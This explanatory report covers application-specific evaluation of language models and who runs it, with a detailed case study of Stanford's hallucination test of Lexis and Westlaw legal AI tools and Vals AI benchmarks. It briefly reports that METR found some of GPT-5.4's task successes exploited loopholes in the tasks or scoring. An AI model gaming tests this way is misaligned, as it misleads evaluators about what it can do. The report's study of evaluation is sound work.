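# Who Can Measure What a Language Model Does in a Given Job: Universities, Vendors and Other Evaluators

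## How a model is measured for a job, and who does the measuring

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces answers, summaries, code and other writing in response to instructions. *Model developers* such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them. *Application vendors* build products on them, such as tools that search case law or help programmers. In this report, *vendor* means either kind of company.

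Buyers know language models largely through published scores. Most scores come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and many benchmarks test something general, such as mathematics or reading comprehension. An *application-specific evaluation* tests how well a system does one defined job. Vendors publish both kinds of score and sometimes plain assurances, as when sellers of legal research tools called their products "hallucination-free", meaning free of invented statements. University researchers, nonprofit groups, commercial testers, governments and customers also publish scores, which do not always agree. Whether an outsider's score deserves more trust than the vendor's depends partly on who the outsider is and partly on choices within the test that the final percentage does not show.

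### From a job to a score

Official guidance on these choices is recent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment in January 2026. The draft divides the work into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* the same year. This guidance, from public institutes in nine countries and the European Union, complements NIST's draft with advice specifically for outside evaluators. In an invented example, a travel insurer is considering buying a system that reads a customer's claim letter alongside the policy and decides whether the policy covers the loss.

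The insurer must first define the job, including whether it covers working out the amount or handling letters in Spanish. If a wrongly refused claim does more damage than a wrongly paid one, the percentage of correct decisions won't show how often the system makes the more damaging error. Evaluators should settle such points before testing and list what the definition leaves out. The aim is *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A multiple-choice exam on insurance law would be cheap, but its construct validity would be poor, since a system could pass it and still overlook an exclusion on page nine of a real policy. Requirements differ a good deal between fields, which is why NIST, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), expects many parts of an evaluation to be specific to the application.

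The insurer next draws 200 letters at random from last year's files as test tasks. If its staff picked letters from memory, they would tend to pick odd ones, and the score would describe performance on odd letters. The files are also unpublished, which lowers the risk of *contamination*, where test material has entered a model's training data and the score partly reflects memory. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) extends the term to answers that a system can look up on the web during the test. One protection is a *holdout set*, items that the evaluator keeps from the vendor. NIST has begun a testing programme on such blind data, at first for models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

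Each letter also needs a correct answer, the *ground truth*. Two experienced claims handlers decide every letter separately, and a third settles their disagreements. This is slow, and the handlers can still be wrong. If they are wrong on 5% of the letters, a flawless system will score 95%. OpenAI lists wrong ground truth, along with ambiguous instructions and missing files, among the "broken problems" that it considers common enough to be a standard risk.

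The *test setup* is everything around the model: the instructions, tools, answer format, number of tries and computing budget. It can matter as much as the choice of model. *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored other groups' models under one fixed procedure, and the results differed from the published ones by a median of about two points over 18 evaluations. On two programming tests the difference was about 13 points; one model's score fell from a published 57.9% to 44.5%. The original scripts had generated or trimmed the answers differently. OpenAI cites tests of hacking skill by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold larger computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tried.

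*Elicitation* is an evaluator's effort to get a model's best performance, mostly by adjusting this setup. The insurer might rewrite its instructions several times, but it must try them out on letters other than the 200. Once it has tuned the instructions on the 200, a good score on them no longer predicts a good score on next month's letters. The International Network calls tuning on the test items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests, as a starting point, tuning on 70 to 80% of the items and keeping the rest for the final score.

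Running the system is mostly record-keeping. The insurer should record the exact model version, the settings and the company hosting the model, since the same model can be weaker or stronger depending on the host. It should also keep every answer in full and run each letter through the model more than once, because answers can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness.

Even when the only possible answers are "covered" and "not covered", a grading program has to find the answer in the model's text. *AuditKIT* (2026) describes a test of three models on 100 short texts in which one model scored 58% and the others 90% or more. When the testers changed how the program extracted the answer, the lowest-scoring model became competitive with the others, though its output was the same. The remaining differences were not statistically significant.

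If the insurer also wants to grade the explanation that the system writes to the customer, it needs a person or a *model judge*, a language model that grades the answers of another. Model judges are cheap and fast. But according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), they are sensitive to the wording of their instructions, their preferences depend on the order of the answers, and they make a fair number of errors, sometimes too lenient and sometimes too harsh. The usual safeguard is to compare a sample of their verdicts with those of human graders. A second model can serve as a weaker check. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, the judge was GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models under test. A judge from another company agreed with 99.6% of its verdicts, and grading its own answers had raised GPT-5.4's score by only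 0.22 of a percentage point. This suggests there was little favouritism in that study, but two models can agree and both be wrong.

A person should also read the model's answers. OpenAI reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes exploited loopholes in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

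### What 80% means

Say the system decides 160 of the 200 letters correctly, or 80%. Another 200 letters from the same files would have given a somewhat different figure, and the *standard error* estimates how different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for answers that are simply right or wrong, where p is the share correct and n the number of questions:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = √0.0008 ≈ 0.028

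The standard error is 2.8 percentage points. The conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the system's accuracy on letters of this kind probably lies between 74.5% and 85.5%.

Comparing two products is harder because both scores are uncertain. If each system is tested on a different set of 200 letters and scores around 80%, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or 4.0 points. The scores must differ by about 8 points (1.96 × 4.0) before the gap is distinguishable from chance, so a vendor that reports 83% against a rival's 79% on tests of this size has not shown that its product is better.

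An evaluator can detect smaller differences without spending more by giving both systems the same letters and comparing their scores letter by letter, which partly cancels out the luck of drawing easy or hard ones. If the two systems' scores correlate at 0.5, the necessary gap falls to about 5.5 points under Miller's formula for paired comparisons. Adding letters helps slowly, since quadrupling the number to 800 only halves the error.

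Related items increase the standard error further. If the 200 letters came in groups of five about the same cancelled flight, and the system got each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the insurer would effectively have 40 observations and a standard error of 6.3 points. This is an extreme case, but Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

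All these error bars account for the random selection of questions, but not for the choice of judge or the phrasing of its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, corrected for these in two applications and found that the ordinary standard errors had been 53 to 70% too small. A larger test makes the problem worse because it shrinks the stated error but not the judge's error.

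### Who runs such tests

Seven kinds of evaluator appear in the cases that follow. The table shows what is typical of each, though every row has exceptions.

| Evaluator | Skill | Money | Access | Stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Knows the model and how to prompt it; may not know the job | Ample | Full, including unreleased versions | Sells the model |
| Application vendor | Knows the product and often the trade | Varies widely | Full for its own product | Sells the product against rivals |
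| University group | Test design, statistics, sometimes a professional faculty | Grants, usually small | Same as a customer's | Publications, reputation, sometimes company funding |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Specialists in testing | Donations and grants | A customer's, or more by agreement | Its mission, and keeping its access |
| Commercial tester | Routine across many models | Fees and subscriptions | A customer's, sometimes early | Its clients may be vendors |
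| Government institute | Measurement, security | Public budget | By agreement or law | Government policy |
| Customer | Knows its own job best; little practice in testing | Whatever the purchase justifies | The product as sold, and its own records | Wants the right choice, or wants to have been right |

A single test can be inexpensive to run. *IBIB* (2026), a test of business AI systems, ran eleven of them for $245.99 in computing charges. Paying experts to establish the correct answers usually costs far more, and so does repeating the work whenever vendors replace their models. Donors have paid for much of the independent work so far, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls that support unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would ease the shortage and bring company money into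 the evaluators' budgets.

### Independence, and why it is not competence

Four questions help show how independent an evaluation is: who pays for it, who controls access to the system, who can block or edit publication, and who gains from the result. An evaluation may be independent in only some of these respects. The answers are more useful than knowing only that someone other than the vendor ran the test, which is often why people call it independent.

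Payment, which includes free computing credits as well as fees, is easier to see than control of access. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed a test, but did not control the computing, funding and model access it ran on, reached partial independence at most. They also cite earlier work arguing that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even if nobody at the company says anything. For evaluators who work inside a company, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access before the review begins, and warns against giving the company too much control over the evaluator's notes and records.

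A vendor that can delete a result has much more power over publication than one that reads a draft to correct factual errors. Outsiders can also gain from a result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that, besides financial conflicts of interest, evaluators may have political or ideological ones, which are harder to identify and contain. An academic may also find a striking failure easier to publish than a dull success.

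*IBIB* is more independent in some respects than in others. All its authors work for Iterate.ai, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. Iterate.ai paid for the whole study and took no credits, discounts or early access from any vendor. No vendor knew of the test beforehand or saw the manuscript. The study is therefore about as independent as a study can be in its funding, access and publication. But several of the eleven systems it ranks come from Iterate.ai's competitors, so the company may gain from the ranking. The authors disclose this and left Iterate.ai's own products out.

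The four questions don't cover the quality of the test. A professor with no ties to any company can still use a careless prompt, only 50 questions and a model judge that nobody has checked. Vend 
or staff can do everything right. Miller, whose formulas appear above, works at Anthropic. Independence removes some reasons for errors in the model's favor, but it doesn't fix small samples or wrong answer keys.

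### The case for the vendor and the case for the outsider

Vendors can argue that they know their product. An outsider who tests a model without a feature it relies on will underestimate what it can do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better in long hacking exercises when the surrounding software condenses earlier steps to keep them available. It describes avoidable under-elicitation, where a test fails to bring out abilities the model has, as a failure of measurement. Vendors also see far more customer requests than any university can, and can build tests from them.

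This argument is strong when the question is what a system can do at its best, but weaker when the question is what a buyer will get. The insurer's clerks will use the product as it comes, and the International Network advises evaluators to approximate the conditions of use where practical. Taking the vendor's advice on setup also has the drawback of letting the vendor help design the test. For example, OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own software for AI agents, though doing so may well give a fairer picture of the models.

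One argument for outside evaluators is that vendors have an incentive to make their own products look good. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a talk in which Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Even without dishonesty, a vendor can bias the evidence through *selective reporting*, which means publishing only the favourable results. If a vendor's product is exactly as good as its rival's and the vendor runs 20 separate comparisons, it has about a 40% chance that at least one will favour its product by a statistically significant margin. Outsiders may also know the profession better, since claims handlers, lawyers and doctors know which mistakes matter in their work and a software company may not.

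The two camps are closer than this suggests, at least on safety testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outside assessors can confirm a developer's claims, use independent methods and supply expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments protect against blind spots. Neither statement is about the performance figures that help to sell a product.

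### How common outside evidence is

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers named when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, so a buyer could seldom compare two companies' announcements directly. Thirty-six came wholly or partly from the developer reporting its own model's score on them. Among the benchmarks' authors, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in universities; for benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. These figures show who wrote the benchmarks and which ones developers chose to advertise, but not who ran them or whether the scores were wrong.

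*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) comes closer to that question by reviewing 40 technical reports, the longer documents that accompany a model's release. Eight included any evaluation by a third party, and eight reran the rival models under one setup, which also helps a reader. Twenty-two copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, which risks the 13-point discrepancies described above. The sample covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so it leaves out most of the products that businesses buy from the largest American companies. Language models classified the reports. A program checked that their quotations existed, but no person checked their interpretations, so the counts are best treated as approximate.

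There are many outside scores, mostly on public leaderboards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results from outside evaluators and developers. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Of 181 sets of results that allowed a comparison between organisations, 94 differed by more than a 5% threshold, though some of those gaps may be noise because the threshold makes no allowance for chance. It is usually impossible to find the cause of a gap, because 96.5% of the results were reported without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both outsiders and developers had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders had given 16.6% of those settings on average and the developers none.

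## Legal research tools: Stanford's test of products sold as free of hallucination

American lawyers look up the law mainly in two databases, LexisNexis's Lexis and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Between October 2023 and January 2024, the two companies added products that answer legal questions in prose and cite sources. Mistakes in such answers can end up in court. According to *VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by the commercial testing company Vals AI, lawyers' AI-assisted court papers contained invented citations or wrong legal analysis in over 370 reported cases worldwide.

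The vendors presented their products as a remedy for hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters had bought for $650 million, wrote that its assistant "does not make up facts". Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, told an interviewer in February 2024 that the technique behind the products reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, collected these claims and found that no vendor had published evidence for them. The companies also disagreed on what "hallucination" meant. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use it only for invented cases and statutes, another for any plausible answer that is completely false. LexisNexis's promise covered only whether a citation links to a real document.

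The technique is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The software searches a database for documents that match the question, then gives their text to a language model, which uses it to write the answer. A RAG system can look up when the Supreme Court decided Brown v. Board of Education instead of relying on what the model retained from training.

Errors can enter at both steps. The search may return a case from the wrong state or one that has been overruled, because overruled opinions read much like valid ones. The model may also misread the right document. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's product, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case with a genuine citation, so the answer was free of hallucination in LexisNexis's narrow sense of the word, but a different judge had written the opinion.

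### 202 questions, registered in advance

Five of the study's six authors work at Stanford and one at Yale. They tested Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and, for comparison, OpenAI's general model GPT-4. They took 20 of their 202 questions from an existing legal benchmark and 20 from a book of practice questions for the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. They wrote or adapted the other 162. The questions fall into four groups:

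- 80 general research questions, including the bar exam questions without their multiple-choice options.
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or date, such as whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard.
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian who absorbs sunlight can be guilty of stealing it from nearby solar panels.
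- 30 questions of plain fact, such as who wrote a given opinion.

The team preregistered the study on 22 March 2024, depositing its plan and questions in a public registry before running them. Without preregistration, a researcher looking for a striking failure could try a thousand questions and report only the 200 with the worst answers, and no reader would know. Preregistration guards against such selective reporting, but not against questions that were unrepresentative from the start. The team disclosed that it had tried one question beforehand and later reworded a few to get a more factual answer. Leaving out the reworded questions barely changed the results.

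Grading took two steps. An answer was *incorrect* if it contained any false statement, and a *refusal* if the product declined to answer or gave something irrelevant. The graders then checked whether the cited sources supported each correct answer. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", citing Obergefell v. Hodges, is correct and *grounded*. "Yes", citing Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning, is correct but *misgrounded*. "Yes" with no citation is *ungrounded*. Every answer then went into one of three classes:

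- accurate: correct and grounded
- incomplete: a refusal, or correct but ungrounded
- hallucinated: incorrect, or correct but misgrounded

This definition is broader than any the vendors used, and more useful to a lawyer, who can discover in seconds that a case does not exist but has to read a real one to find that the tool misdescribed it. Long answers are more likely to fail under this rule, since one false sentence fails the whole answer. The rule is lenient on partial answers, which count as correct if what they contain is true.

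Graders with legal knowledge read every answer, because the team judged that language models could not yet tell a court's ruling from its passing remarks. One of three people graded each answer. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, graded a sample of 48 again and gave the same class to 41 of them, or 85.4%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so the authors also report Cohen's kappa, which removes it:

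κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.77

The graders agreed on 85.4% of answers, and a kappa of 0.77 implies that they would have agreed on about 37% by chance alone. Their agreement therefore covered roughly three quarters of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, which is respectable for legal judgments. But they still disagreed on one answer in seven, so differences of a few points between products mean little.

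### What the products got wrong in spring 2024

The last two columns help to interpret the results. The first of them is calculated here from the article's percentages.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, ignoring incomplete answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
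| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 175 words |

The 16-point gap between the hallucination rates of Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw product is too large to be due to chance. With 202 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, even ignoring the precision gained by giving both products the same questions. Westlaw's longer answers explain part of the gap because, as the authors note, a longer answer has more chances to be wrong. If errors were spread evenly through the text, about 31% of Lexis+ AI's complete answers would have been wrong at Westlaw's length, compared with 44% of Westlaw's. Length therefore accounts for roughly a little under half the gap.

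All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but the comparison somewhat favored them. GPT-4 had no database to search, and the researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to answer when it would otherwise have expressed doubt.

A busy reader would miss many of the errors. The Westlaw product cited a Supreme Court case for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan, although the Court held the opposite in that case. Another of its answers described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on car searches as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, where faulty reasoning about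 the retrieved text contributed to 61%.

These results are for products from early 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI in late April of that year, just after the team finished testing the first. The Westlaw product appeared to run on GPT-4, which several generations of models have since replaced. The percentages are therefore too old to be a good basis for choosing between the two vendors.

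### The product that universities could not get

Thomson Reuters had been selling AI-Assisted Research, its main research product, to law firms since November 2023. The company refused the Stanford team's three requests for access, so the team tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. That product is available through Westlaw but searches only Thomson Reuters' in-house guides, templates and checklists. The study first came out in May 2024 as a preprint, a paper posted before a journal has reviewed it. It reported that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and Ask Practical Law AI answered 18% accurately.

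Critics objected at once. LawSites, a legal technology news site, reported that their main complaint was that the study compared products that were not comparable. Its editor, Bob Ambrogi, added that the authors had compared Dahn's "nearly zero" claim with results from a product Dahn had not been talking about. The preprint illustrated Practical Law's failings with the question of why Justice Ginsburg dissented in Obergefell. She did not dissent, and the product failed to point this out. Greg Lambert, chief knowledge services officer at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked the Westlaw product the same question and got the right answer.

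Thomson Reuters replied, in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that Practical Law was not intended for researching cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* explained that the product's designers had built it to decline questions outside its own guides, which would account for many of the incomplete answers. LexisNexis replied that the researchers had never contacted it, though they had not needed to, since it had opened Lexis+ AI to law schools. It also said that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination and that the April release dealt with many of the problems.

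Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw product. The company says it did so in the days before publication, when the researchers had offered it an advance copy, but the researchers say it was after the first release. They ran the questions on the product between 23 and 27 May. The revised study appeared about a week after the original, according to Lerner, a columnist at Law360 Pulse, which LexisNexis owns. Thomson Reuters had written that it was "confident the results will be positive". The Westlaw product answered 42% of the questions accurately, compared with about 20% for Practical Law, but it hallucinated almost twice as often.

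Lambert remained critical. In 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools*, he pointed out that Thomson Reuters had withheld the product from every university, not just Stanford, and that the first version mentioned the problem only on page 9. He suspected the team of publishing early to pressure the company into granting access. His complaint about the first version seems fair, since a comparison of two companies' research products should say in its opening lines that it leaves out one company's main product. But refusing every university kept Stanford from testing the product just as refusing Stanford alone would have. Thomson Reuters had also denied access three times, then made it possible within days of an embarrassing paper, which suggests that no technical obstacle had prevented it.

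In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis told customers that its product gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Thomson Reuters'. That was true of Thomson Reuters' Practical Law product, but the ratio was only about one and a half for its Westlaw product. In the same post, LexisNexis conceded that no such tool could be 100% accurate and narrowed its promise to its linked citations. LexisNexis was therefore advertising the ranking from a test whose hallucination rate it disputed. Outside figures can reach buyers in this selective form even when the evaluator has published everything.

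### Were the questions too hard?

Responding to the revised study for Thomson Reuters, Dahn wrote that internal tests showed accuracy of approximately 90% "based on how our customers use it". Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this with Stanford's 42%. Dahn suggested that one reason for the difference was that the researchers had used question types "we very rarely or never see". The company's procedure sounds careful, with two lawyers grading each answer to hundreds of real questions and a third, more senior lawyer settling disagreements, but the company did not publish the questions, the answers or its definition of accuracy.

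The Stanford team's data are evidence against the objection that trick questions caused the products' poor results. Only 22 of the 202 questions had a false premise, and including them raised the products' measured accuracy. Accuracy was highest on those questions, partly because the graders gave credit for a reply that no relevant source existed. Going along with a user's mistake contributed to 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and to none of Westlaw's.

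It is harder to dismiss the complaint that the whole set of questions was more difficult than a lawyer's ordinary work. Magesh and colleagues concede that they made it difficult on purpose and that their rates do not estimate how often the products fail in everyday use. But they were testing the vendors' claim that RAG had solved hallucination, and hard questions are a fair test of that claim because a product sold as free of hallucination should not hallucinate on them either.

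How far could the mix of questions reconcile 42% with 90%? Suppose the Westlaw product is right 42% of the time on questions like Stanford's and always right on everything else. If s is the share of customers' questions that resemble Stanford's, then

42s + 100(1 − s) = 90, so s = 10 / 58 ≈ 17%

At most about one customer question in six could then be like Stanford's, or fewer than one in ten if the product were right on 95% of the other questions. Yet many of Stanford's questions cover things lawyers do look up, such as which rule applies in a particular state or whether a later decision has changed it. A looser definition of accuracy may explain some of the difference, since Lambert noted that Stanford's graders failed an answer with five points of reasoning if one was wrong. Thomson Reuters' figure could be correct, but nobody outside the company can check it until the company releases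 at least a random sample of its customers' questions, with clients' details removed.

### Vals AI: a test that vendors may leave

Unlike Stanford, Vals AI tests a vendor's product only with the vendor's consent. It uses tasks the product was built for and lets each vendor withdraw before publication. This avoids disputes like the one over Practical Law, but the published results leave out vendors that decline or withdraw.

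The first report, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, including answering questions about documents, summarising them and marking up contracts. Vendors chose which tasks to enter. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, Thomson Reuters entered its assistant CoCounsel in four tasks, and it beat the baseline set by human lawyers in all four. Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* reports that Harvey, a legal AI company, entered six and outscored the lawyers in four, with 94.8% on document questions. Lexis+ AI withdrew from everything except legal research, which Vals AI had postponed to a separate report. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* predicted that readers would take the withdrawal, "rightly or wrongly", as a sign that its scores were very poor.

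The legal research report followed in October 2025. Large law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers, and Vals AI later discarded one because of a wording error. No vendor saw the questions in advance. Vals AI submitted each question to each product at least three times in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored every answer without knowing which product had written it, or whether a person had. A US law firm provided the baseline. Its lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool that did not rely on generative AI.

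Accuracy made up half the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025) gives the components for one product and for the lawyers:

- Alexi: 0.5 × 80 + 0.4 × 75 + 0.1 × 70 = 77%
- Lawyers: 0.5 × 71 + 0.4 × 68 + 0.1 × 60 = 68.7%, which Vals AI rounds to 69%

The four products, Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and OpenAI's ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78%. As with the insurer's 200 letters, a 4-point gap is too small to rank them. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT's 80% equalled the average of the three specialist products, which did better only at citing sources, by 6 points. General models seem to have improved a lot since Stanford tested GPT-4, although ChatGPT could search the web and the two tests used different questions and scoring rules.

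The products' win over the lawyers needs more caution. Vals AI acknowledges that the lawyers wrote shorter answers, which lost marks for leaving out elements of the reference answer, and that they had fewer scores of zero than the products. The scoring rules therefore favoured thoroughness over brevity, while a client paying by the hour may prefer brevity. The reported margins are also hard to reconcile with the overall scores. Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by 31 points on average, and that the lawyers won by 9 points on the questions where they did better. That would make the products' average lead about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but their overall lead was only about 7. Vals AI may have calculated the margins on a different basis from the totals.

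Vals AI's later test has no scores for the most widely used research products, including those from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two companies whose claims prompted the Stanford study. Those two did not opt in, and vLex, which had taken part in February, withdrew before publication, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* also noted the market leaders' absence in its headline.

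A right to withdraw raises the published average even if every score is reported honestly. Suppose that scores for all legal research products follow a bell curve with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and that every vendor below the mean withdraws. The mean of the upper half of a bell curve is 0.8 standard deviations above the centre, so the published average would be 78%. The average would rise even if all the products were equally good. If their scores varied only by chance, with a standard error of 3 points, and the lower-scoring half withdrew, the rest would look 2.4 points better on average than they are. Nobody can say how large the bias was in October 2025, because readers cannot tell whether a vendor withdrew because it scored badly, distrusted the method or was about to replace its product. A similar problem arises on public leaderboards when a company tests several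 versions of a model and discloses only the best.

Vendors that stayed in the evaluation had good results to advertise. Alexi told customers, "In a year when many chose not to be tested, Alexi did and excelled." On its page about Alexi, Vals AI credits the company with "top-tier accuracy", though Alexi's score of 80% equalled the average of all participants. Vals AI discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers. None of this means that the graders, who worked blind, were biased. But Vals AI had promised not to publish a score that a vendor disliked, a restriction the Stanford team did not have.

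### The 2026 rounds

According to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, Tara Waters of Vals AI said after the October report that the company would repeat its tests more often, with more automation but still with human reviewers. The legal results Vals AI has published in 2026 mostly cover general models, which it can test without asking anyone. Its *LegalBench* (2026) ranks 149 of them on legal reasoning tasks. In October the top three, two Claude models from Anthropic and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored about 88%, within 0.3 points of each other. Most of these tasks supply the text to reason about, whereas a legal research product has to find it.

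A second project, with NextLadder Ventures, tested how well 23 models could guide people with civil legal problems. *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the models explained the law better than they referred people to help nearby, meeting only 30% to 50% of the criteria for local referrals. Testing this specific job revealed a weakness that a general legal score near 88% would have hidden. The results still don't help a law firm decide whether to buy Lexis or Westlaw.

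Thomson Reuters has built its own benchmark, CoCoBench. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks. Alexander, the company's vice president for the product's reliability, argues that a high score means little if the tasks do not resemble legal work. The company had earlier made the same objection to Stanford's test. But the company chose the tasks in its own evaluation, and 50 is a small number. If the attorneys marked each one simply pass or fail, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

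Vals AI has more money for such work than any university group in this field is likely to have. It raised $40 million in August 2026 at a $400 million valuation, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised it. That could pay for subscriptions to the missing products and for lawyers to grade them. The funding also brought in investors who expect growth, and the companies Vals AI tests can be its customers.

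### Contracts that restrict testing

Vendors can limit by contract what an evaluator with a subscription may do. LexisNexis's general terms prohibit access by computer program. The Stanford team pasted its questions into the products by hand, and it cites the restrictions on access as one reason it stopped at 202 questions.

Some software licences forbid users to publish test results. The practice began with databases. In 1983 Dina Bitton, David DeWitt and Carolyn Turbyfill of the University of Wisconsin published a benchmark for database software on which Oracle's product did poorly. By DeWitt's account, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the head of the department and demanded that DeWitt be fired. The university kept him, but Oracle changed its licence to forbid customers from disclosing benchmark results without its consent. Other database companies copied this *DeWitt clause*,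 and academic papers began comparing products under names such as "DBMS-X", so buyers could not tell which products had been tested.

Such terms have lasted. Microsoft's licence for SQL Server 2019, a database, requires users to get written approval before disclosing a benchmark result. Amazon's cloud terms of the early 2020s were milder, allowing customers to publish tests if they gave enough detail for others to repeat them and let Amazon test the customers' own products in return. It is unclear whether courts would enforce these clauses. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using wording that barred reviews and benchmark results without its consent. The court ruled on the grounds that the wording was deceptive, and did not strike down such clauses in general. A university's lawyers may advise against publishing even if the university would probably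 win in court.

For AI models, the more common worry is that a tester will break the rules on use. Developers forbid customers to provoke harmful output or get around safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that the large developers make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who work in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting vulnerabilities. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend their accounts for such work. A trusted third party, such as a university, could vet the researchers so that the company does not choose who evaluates it.

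The proposal is about safety research, and it is unclear whether it would protect someone who measures how often a legal product misstates a ruling. It also would not have given the Stanford team access to the Westlaw product, because the team had no account to lose. Law firms do have accounts, and Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the study, told Lerner that firms should use their purchasing power to make vendors benchmark their products in public. Firms have been more inclined to test in private. Paul Weiss, which has annual revenue of more than $2 billion, evaluated Harvey for its own use and published no figures.

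## Medical triage: the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health and its replication

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, were able to test ChatGPT Health with the same access as any other customer. The Stanford team, by contrast, was turned away by Thomson Reuters three times before it could test the Westlaw product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot meant for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, five members of the Mount Sinai team began entering cases through the ordinary website, and they finished on 11 January. Nature Medicine published the results on 23 February.

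They tested *triage*, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, but its launch announcement mentioned recommending "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". The two possible errors in triage are *under-triage*, telling people to wait when they need a hospital, and *over-triage*, sending them to a doctor when rest at home would do.

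### How the test worked

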